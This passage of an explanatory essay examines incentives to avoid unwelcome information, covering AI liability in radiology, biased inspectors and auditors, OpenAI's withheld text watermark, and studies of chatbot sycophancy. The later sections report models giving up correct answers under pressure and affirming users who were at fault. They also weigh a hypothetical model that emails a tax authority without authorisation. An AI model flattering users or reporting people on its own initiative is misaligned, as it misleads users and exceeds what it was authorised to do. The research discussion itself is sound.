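The incentive is much weaker for injuries that appear at once, because victims can prove the cause more easily. AI could therefore matter most for harms that are currently hard to trace. A worker who catches a disease at a food plant usually has to prove that the job contributed to it. Alexander and colleagues cite a finding that denial rates for occupational disease claims can be up to three times those for injury claims. An AI system that maps microbes around the plant could supply the proof. It could also prevent the infection, but the employer currently pays for few such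 infections and so gains little from preventing them.

### The radiologist who overrules the AI

Doctors face a different problem once their hospital installs an AI system, because its findings may be used to judge theirs. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. One concerned a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

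The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. Brown University reports these results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
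| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its all-clear results are sometimes wrong (with the rate) | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein calls the increase in the last row an "AI penalty". He suspects people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and says that when they know the AI's error rate, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it.

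The penalty applies to each lawsuit, so an accurate AI doesn't necessarily raise a radiologist's total liability. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds that lead to lawsuits. At the rate in the experiment, the patients would win an average of 5.6 of those lawsuits. Now suppose an AI flags nine of the ten bleeds, and the radiologist accepts six of those flags. The radiologist still misses three bleeds that the AI found and one that it didn't, and the patients win an average of 2.75 lawsuits. The radiologist would lose more lawsuits with the AI than without it only if they rejected at least seven of its nine correct flags.

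The penalty may instead push radiologists to accept warnings they believe are false. The Swedish mammography trial kept false alarms low partly because radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings, which would be harder if each rejected warning could later be cited in court.

Hospitals can reduce the risk by having radiologists read scans both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if they had also read it before seeing the AI's result. But a hospital that bought the AI to save reading time would lose some of that saving.

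AI can also protect a doctor who follows its advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

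When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to doctors who accepted its advice and 4.74 to doctors who rejected it. The other two groups showed the same pattern. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice. Americans were also more forgiving of a non-standard dose if the AI had recommended it (5.16) than if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice (4.74).

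Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to using AI. But the doctor in every version had consulted an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether a doctor would be safer without one. Both experiments also used short written cases instead of full trials.

Fear of liability may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that liability was the main ethical and legal worry before the software arrived. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They reasoned that they knew the patient's history and could see earlier images, while the software analysed each X-ray on its own.

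### Liability for unequal accuracy

A liability rule can also discourage doctors from using AI for the patients the rule is meant to protect. American anti-discrimination rules make health care providers responsible for discriminatory use of clinical algorithms. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor who chooses between two treatments and can consult an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. A doctor who follows the AI and gives a patient from that group the wrong treatment may be liable.

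In the model, the doctor consults the AI when the right treatment is uncertain enough to justify the cost. For disadvantaged patients, the share of cases in which this happens is

s = 2ρ − 1 − 2k − 2(1 − ρ)L

where ρ is the AI's accuracy for that group, k is the net cost of consulting it, and L is the weight the doctor gives to liability for an error. Both k and L are fractions of the benefit of the right treatment. Liability does not apply if the AI is equally accurate for both groups, so the last term then disappears.

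Suppose k is 0.05 and L is 0.5, and an AI is 90% accurate for the advantaged group and 85% accurate for the disadvantaged one. The doctor consults it for 70% of advantaged patients and 45% of disadvantaged ones. Without liability, the doctor would consult it for 60% of disadvantaged patients. An AI that is 84% accurate for everyone is less accurate for both groups, but the doctor would consult it for 58% of disadvantaged patients. The liability rule can therefore lead the doctor to consult a less accurate AI more often for disadvantaged patients because it is equally accurate for both groups.

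The developer may respond by improving the AI. Luan and colleagues find that, under some conditions, a small increase in liability reduces the use of AI for disadvantaged patients, while a larger one gives the developer enough reason to improve accuracy for them, so use rises again. Above a certain level of liability, the developer switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. They also show that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the developer may greatly lower accuracy for the advantaged group and only slightly raise it for the disadvantaged group.

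These results are theoretical, with no estimates of real liability costs, and the model leaves out ordinary malpractice claims. It also assumes that the legal risk disappears once accuracy is equal. The actual rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination, so a hospital might comply while using an AI with some remaining differences in accuracy.

Moving liability from the doctor to the developer would not always encourage adoption either. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who can check an AI's output at a cost. If the developer pays for any harm, the expert has less reason to check. An expert who worries about their reputation may foresee this and avoid using the AI. But developer liability also gives the developer a reason to make the AI more accurate, and in the model it is the better rule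 unless expert checking is critical.

### When looking harder makes the record worse

Even without a lawsuit, an organisation can also suffer for what it finds if outsiders judge it by the number of problems it records. Hospitals that search harder for blood clots find more of them, so a public measure that counts clots after surgery makes those hospitals look less safe. Researchers call this surveillance bias.

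Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, studied Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned for clots least often did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for the patients' risk. The quarter that scanned most often did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000. The hospitals that scanned least recorded about 16 clots per 100 scans, while those that scanned most recorded about 6 extra clots for every 100 extra scans. One would expect this if hospitals that scan more also scan patients with less obvious symptoms.

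Hospitals whose patients really have more clots would also order more scans, so this correlation does not prove surveillance bias. But hospitals with the best scores for features such as accreditation recorded more clots than those with the worst scores (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). They did so even though they took the recommended steps to prevent clots more often (95.5% against 93.3%). Their patients may have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed, though better detection is a plausible explanation.

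An AI that noticed more clots on the same scans would affect a hospital's record in the same way. The hospital's managers would be in the position of the Coverity customer whose error chart jumped after a tool upgrade. When Bilimoria and colleagues published their study, public reports already included clot rates and payment schemes were about to use them, so a hospital could lose money as well as reputation.

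Car makers face a similar problem with crash reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer that can record detailed data and access its cars remotely may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them, while a company without that access may rely on customers to tell it. The counts are also not adjusted for the number of cars or distance travelled, so a higher count does not show that a company's cars are less safe.

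The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls this a significant weakness, because companies that don't collect the data may say they have nothing to report. It cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to send crash data. This doesn't show that Ford avoided the information on purpose.

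Consumer Reports wants the reporting duty to cover any company that is technically able to monitor its cars, but NHTSA kept the existing definition in May 2026. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and points out that notice can come from any source, including news stories and lawsuits. A company without remote monitoring therefore still has to report a crash it reads about in the news, but the order doesn't require it to look for crashes.

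### When ignorance stops being a defence

Courts can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known. Alexander and colleagues cite the legal economist Steven Shavell, who showed that courts often try to judge companies as if those companies had gathered the right amount of information about a risk. When courts cannot tell how much that is, they rely on what companies in the industry customarily know. A new AI tool is therefore easiest to avoid while few competitors use it. Once most competitors use it, the customary level of knowledge rises, and a company without the tool may look negligent.

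Lawmakers and courts can act before customs change. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate harms they have chosen not to study. Alexander and colleagues adapt one of Wagner's proposals to AI, under which a court could presume a company was negligent if it failed to use a tool that might have revealed the risk. The American rule on discriminatory algorithms already requires some investigation by making providers look for unequal performance.

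The details of such a rule determine whether it rewards accuracy or only adoption. The table shows the lettuce plant's average cost per contaminated batch, in thousands of dollars, before labour savings.

| What happens in court | No camera | 80% camera | 95% camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims win 10% of the time if the plant didn't know | 100 | 260 | 290 |
| Victims win 50% of the time if the plant had no camera, and 10% if its camera missed the batch | 500 | 260 | 290 |
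| Victims win 50% of the time if the plant didn't know, with or without a camera | 500 | 340 | 310 |

In the second row, going without a camera is now negligent, so the plant wants one, but it still prefers the less accurate camera because courts usually excuse what that camera misses. It prefers the more accurate camera only in the last row, where an unnoticed contaminated batch costs it more on average than a recall. Punishing plants more harshly for knowingly shipping contaminated batches would not change any of these figures, because a plant that knows a batch is contaminated already recalls it.

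Strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove fault, can have the same effect as the last row. De Chiara and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products. But victims may still have to prove what caused the harm. Some American states made it easier for workers to claim compensation for COVID-19 by classing it as an occupational disease, but Alexander and colleagues report that many workers' claims still failed because of disputes over causation. For harms like these, a company can benefit from ignorance even under strict liability.

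Not knowing protects an organisation least when the harm comes to light anyway. A missed brain bleed will often become obvious when the patient gets worse, and someone can then recheck the original scan. More than half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when there had been no AI to warn the radiologist. A hospital that refused an accurate AI to avoid creating evidence would still face lawsuits over missed bleeds, probably more than if it had used the AI.

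## Do customers avoid inspectors and models that report unwelcome facts?

Managers who would rather not know about contamination in their food plant can decline to buy a detector. Where the law requires an inspection, a business cannot refuse it, but it can often choose the inspector. An inspector who reports every problem may then lose customers to one who overlooks a few.

Economists have measured this in two markets that do not involve AI: car emissions tests in New York and pollution audits in India.

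### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, licensed private stations conduct emissions tests, and most of them also repair cars. When economists studied the market, the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations had to compete on something other than price. Car owners want to pass, and when a dirty car passes, other people breathe most of the exhaust.

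*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 7% of cars failed. For each additional station within 0.2 miles, the pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjusting for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor therefore turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

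Areas with many stations might have higher pass rates for reasons unrelated to competition, so the study also examined cases where competition should not matter. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also did not affect the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

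The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, and the test rules made this easier for model years up to 2000 than for later ones. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Healthier cars or better repairs would not explain why the effect stopped after model year 2000.

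Strict stations lost customers. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, a drop of about 4.6 percentage points given the average return rate of 42%. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needs $2,200 of service and repairs a year, about half of which is gross profit. If returning owners had all of this work done at the station, failing a car would cost the station an average of about $50 a year, more than the fee for the test.

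Bennett and colleagues also say that new stations led a "race to the bottom", which is a stronger claim than their figures support. With each added competitor, pass rates rose by 0.22 points more at new stations than at established ones, but new stations started almost a point lower. A new station therefore needed more than four close competitors to become more lenient than an established one, and the average station had 1.6.

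Competition between stations was not randomly assigned, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. The state also enforced its rules. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence and also tested a remedy. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than the required measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

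Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

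To compare the two systems, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that anyone would check their readings. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows the share of readings within the legal limit.

| | According to auditors | According to the repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
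| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of repeat measurements. More than half of the repeat measurements exceeded the limit.

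Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the reformed one. Their behaviour therefore depended on the terms of the job, which can explain the result even if the reform did not attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories.

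The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor, or replace a strict auditor with a lenient one despite repeat measurements. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Some false reporting continued under the full reform, since 39% of the smoke readings were suspiciously close to the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

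Neither study shows how common the problem is in other industries, but it does occur outside pollution control. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for, became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

AI developers face a similar choice when their customers want to hide something from others. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT may not want the teacher to know, and a watermark would let the teacher find out.

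A language model writes one word at a time, often choosing at random among several that would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that with a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few words that came before. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether its words fit the pattern. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models and found no significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Customers who object to a watermark therefore probably object to what other people can learn from it rather than to the quality of the writing.

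In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it. According to internal documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, the watermark was 99.9% effective when there was enough text, and staff had debated it for two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) adds that the technology had been ready for about a year.

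In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed opinion on a tool for detecting AI text. People around the world supported the idea by four to one, but ChatGPT's own users were less keen. Among those users, 69% expected such a tool to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not (cited in Willison, 2024).

These surveys asked groups with different interests. The general public includes teachers, employers and readers, who would benefit from knowing when text is AI-generated, while ChatGPT's users are the people a watermark might expose. The 30% figure may overstate the commercial risk, because people do not always do what they say in surveys, and "less" could mean only slightly less. The figure also applies only if a rival has no watermark, in which case OpenAI is like a strict emissions station competing with a lenient one nearby.

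OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said its watermarking method was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. It also pointed out that even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text.

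Later figures suggest that these were real problems. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises results that OpenAI published in October 2026 for a text watermark. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Changing a quarter of the words reduced that to 17%.

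Suppose a school checks 10,000 short passages. If half of them carry the watermark, the detector flags 4,000 correctly and 50 by mistake, so about 99% of its flags are right. If only 1% carry it, the detector makes 80 correct flags and 99 mistaken ones. If the students who submitted the watermarked passages also change a quarter of the words, only 17 flags are correct, and a teacher who trusted every flag would accuse about six innocent students for each guilty one. The detector would work better on longer essays, and a higher threshold would reduce false accusations.

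The reports show that OpenAI knew it might lose users if it added a watermark, but they do not show that this was the deciding reason for its hesitation. A company that was not worried about losing users might also have hesitated to release the detector, because honest students had reason to worry about it and dishonest ones could defeat it.

### Marking rules in 2026

From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI in Europe to mark its output in a way that machines can detect, with a transition period for older models. Under the voluntary code that accompanies the law, developers are responsible for marking output, while deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026). Anthropic says that it and several other large developers signed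 the code in July, among about 190 signatories in all.

A shared rule should weaken the argument about rivals, because a customer who leaves one developer over its watermark may find one at the next developer too. But developers have applied the rule differently. Anthropic is marking text from new Claude models worldwide because, it says, it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and Rijo reports that businesses using OpenAI's models through its API can opt in.

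OpenAI has been quicker to mark images and audio than text. It began attaching signed origin information to images in 2024, and according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added hidden watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. The delay for text is consistent with users objecting more to marked text, but also with OpenAI's 2024 explanation that it put images and audio first because they were riskier.

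Outside Europe, developers often have no legal duty to mark text. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that the United States has no federal requirement and that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. China's rules go further than the EU's.

Some customers have complained about Claude's watermark. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, reports strong objections from small businesses and online communities. It also describes a tool that, according to its developer, Guillaume Meyer, can remove the mark. Meyer says he dislikes how Claude does its watermarking and doesn't want to help people commit fraud.

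The main complaint about Claude's text watermark is that it can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own press release, uses Claude only to tidy it up, and then finds that the text carries an AI signature. According to Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026), the AI Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a visible label. CEPA says the labelling rule does not apply to text that has had genuine human review or editorial control. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words for the mark to register, but agrees that a detector cannot tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

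An accurate detector can therefore mislead a client, who may learn that Claude was involved and wrongly conclude that nobody at the press office wrote anything. Customers who object for this reason are objecting to the result's ambiguity, unlike a student who objects because it would expose a ghostwritten essay.

These complaints do not show how many customers have left. Customers also have less to fear because few outsiders can check for a watermark so far. OpenAI is offering detection to researchers first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and Anthropic said in August that its detection service would come soon. In December, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large developers were still struggling to let people check text. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and used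 to work at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public. If those tools arrive while some rivals still sell unmarked text outside Europe, Anthropic's sales there would show whether users act on what they told OpenAI in 2023.

### Telling the user, labelling the output and reporting the user

A deployer may welcome a model's candour with some people but not with others. Suppose an accountant asks a model to prepare a company's accounts, and the model finds that the company seems to have counted the same sale twice. The model could tell the accountant. It could label the finished accounts as prepared with the help of AI, so that banks and investors know. If it can send email, it could also write to the tax authority.

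Telling the accountant is ordinary honesty, and it lets the accountant check the invoices, correct the model if it is wrong, and decide what to do. A deployer that prefers a silent model is directly penalizing correctness, whether it wants to avoid creating a record or to keep users happy by agreeing with them.

Third parties can learn from a label how the accounts were produced, but not whether they are correct. The same label can apply to every customer without the model evaluating anyone's conduct, and customers can know about it in advance.

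Writing to the tax authority is a much larger step, and a deployer could have good reasons to refuse a model that might do it. One reason is that the model could be wrong. If a model handles 100,000 jobs, 10 of which involve real fraud, and reports 90% of the frauds and 0.1% of the innocent jobs, it will send 9 correct reports and about 100 false ones. The model may have seen only part of the records, and an accountant might be able to explain the second entry in a minute. Security analysts have the same trouble with benign triggers.

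Another reason is privacy. The accounts may contain information about employees and clients who have done nothing wrong, and a lawyer or doctor may have a legal duty to keep such information confidential. Also, neither the company nor the law has authorised the model to report to anyone. A false report could start an investigation that seriously harms an innocent company, and it may be unclear who should be held responsible.

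So a company may reject such a model because of worries about privacy and authorisation rather than an objection to honesty. One test would be to offer it a model that raises the same concern with the accountant or with a compliance officer inside the company. If the company rejects that model too, those worries explain little of its decision.

But internal reporting doesn't protect investors if the managers who receive the report committed the fraud. Society already has ways to deal with this. Factories in Gujarat hired auditors who sent their reports to the regulator as well as the factory. The law gave the auditors that role, the factories knew about it, and under the reform another team repeated some of the auditors' measurements. A model that reported under similar conditions would avoid some of the objections, although someone would still need to check its reports for false alarms.

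### How closely do models resemble inspectors?

The comparison works best when someone uses a model to satisfy a third party. A company might ask a model to assess its safety records for a regulator, or to value a house for a lender. Like the car owner, the company benefits from a favourable result even if it is false, because the regulator or lender relies on it.

AI could make it easier to shop for a favourable report. A car owner has to drive to another station, but a company can give the same records to five models in a few minutes and submit the most favourable answer. Suppose each model misses a serious problem 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of the five finds nothing wrong is

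1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

With more accurate models that miss the problem 5% of the time, the chance falls to 23%. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the true chances would be lower. Still, the company can get a lenient report even if no developer has built a lenient model, and it has a reason to leave out the most accurate ones.

However, people often ask a model for advice that they will rely on themselves. An owner who wants a polluting car to pass its emissions test probably still wants to know if its brakes are failing. A company that uses AI to find faults in its own product before customers do also wants the truth. If users still prefer a pleasing answer in such cases, their liking for agreement is a more likely cause than the incentives of an inspection market.

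New York fixed the price of inspections, so stations had few ways to attract customers other than passing their cars. AI developers also compete on price, speed and ability, so a deployer might accept a model that reports more unwelcome facts because it is also the best at writing code. A mechanic can also be more lenient with regular customers than with strangers, while a developer usually sells one model to customers with conflicting wishes, including banks and regulators that want strict answers. But the developer can still let deployers instruct the model to play down certain problems or leave them out of its reports.

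Gujarat's remedy depended on a regulator that could assign the auditors and repeat their measurements. The closest equivalent for AI would be to have the regulator or lender who relies on a report choose the model, set its instructions and check a sample of its answers. The company could then no longer pick the most lenient of five reports, though it could still decide which records the model receives.

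## Do users prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones?

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually rely on the answer themselves, unlike a company shopping for a lenient report, and they generally say they want the truth. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. In experiments, however, people like a chatbot less when it is much less agreeable than current models, but making it more agreeable than current models does little or nothing to increase their liking.

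### Four kinds of sycophancy

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has put his family's savings into one company's shares. The chatbot warns that this is riskier than a broad fund, but when he objects, it agrees that the shares are safer. This is factual capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. A one-sided argument would list only the reasons to keep the shares, though every sentence could still be true. Moral affirmation would be to tell him that he was right not to consult his wife, and flattery would be to praise his instinct for business.

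Researchers use "sycophancy" for all four. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, while only 12 covered open praise of the user. Of the 106 experts they also surveyed, about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem and about 75% that users prefer sycophantic answers, but the experts differed widely on which behaviours count as sycophancy.

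Changing the definition of sycophancy can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that involves disputing a model's factual answers, but as the least sycophantic on one that covers personal advice.

Naveed and Fain found similar inconsistencies within a single model. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini both without special instructions and with prompts to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic.

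| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after a user repeatedly disputes them | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Supports both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Warmer feedback if the user likes the work (50% = no effect) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
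| Correct answers to neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

The strongly sycophantic version was by far the worst at sticking to a correct answer, but it validated users no more often than the mildly sycophantic one. The ordinary version was the most likely to give warmer feedback on work the user liked. All four versions had about the same knowledge (last row), so the large differences in the first row came from how they responded to pressure.

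Different kinds of sycophancy also affect people differently. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Steve Rathje and others in which validating language mainly made a chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. A developer might therefore be able to remove much of what misleads users without losing much of what they enjoy.

### Advice about personal conflicts

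The clearest evidence that users reward sycophancy comes from research on moral affirmation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate in one set of cases was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

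That set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the top human reply, a commenter said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

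Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either approve or disapprove of their actions.

After the live chat, people who had received approval felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

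Participants nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. In the live chat and one of the other experiments, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust.

These experiments compare approving replies with disapproving ones. They leave out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. Every group received advice, so the experiments cannot show that an approving chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than they would have been without one.

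### Adding more agreement

Users show no such enthusiasm when a chatbot becomes more agreeable than usual. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the task, they then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

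After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to keep it or switch to another for a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so each choice had a small chance of taking effect. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants chose to keep their chatbot about 65% of the time, and 1.5 percentage points less often if it was the more sycophantic one.

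The 95% confidence interval for that last difference runs from about three points less often to no difference. This is weak evidence that people dislike extra sycophancy, but good evidence that they don't strongly prefer it in these tasks. The underlying model had a larger effect, with participants about five points more likely to stay with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o.

The more sycophantic chatbot may have seemed less useful because it left out information. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning, which narrowed the gap between those leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a somewhat one-sided chatbot raises points that people had overlooked. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap.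 Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers compare different levels of sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other version disapproved of them. Participants therefore preferred roughly the current level to a much lower one. Conlon and Schwardmann started from the current level and raised it, so the two findings could both hold if people like the agreement they already get but don't want more.

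The tasks also differed. A verdict on a quarrel affects how people see themselves, and they may never find out whether it was fair. A wrong tax estimate could cost participants a bonus, so they had a reason to value information over reassurance. Participants also asked for a chatbot's help less often on moral tasks than on others. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might have stronger effects in decisions involving ego or identity.

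The studies also measured demand differently. Cheng and colleagues asked people who had seen only one kind of reply whether they would return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants saw both versions over ten tasks and made choices that could affect a later conversation. The second method is closer to how people choose between products, but the stakes were small.

### Are current models near users' preferred level?

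Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. Testing this requires comparing versions of a model that give more and less validation than current ones on the same task. Naveed and Fain ran such a test with 200 people. Each person discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

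The objective version did worst, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary version, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26. Participants also found it less respectful, although its instructions told it to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version's scores differed significantly from the ordinary version's, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed declines as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann measured. Together, the two experiments point more to a plateau in user approval, beginning somewhere near the current level of sycophancy, than to a sharp peak.

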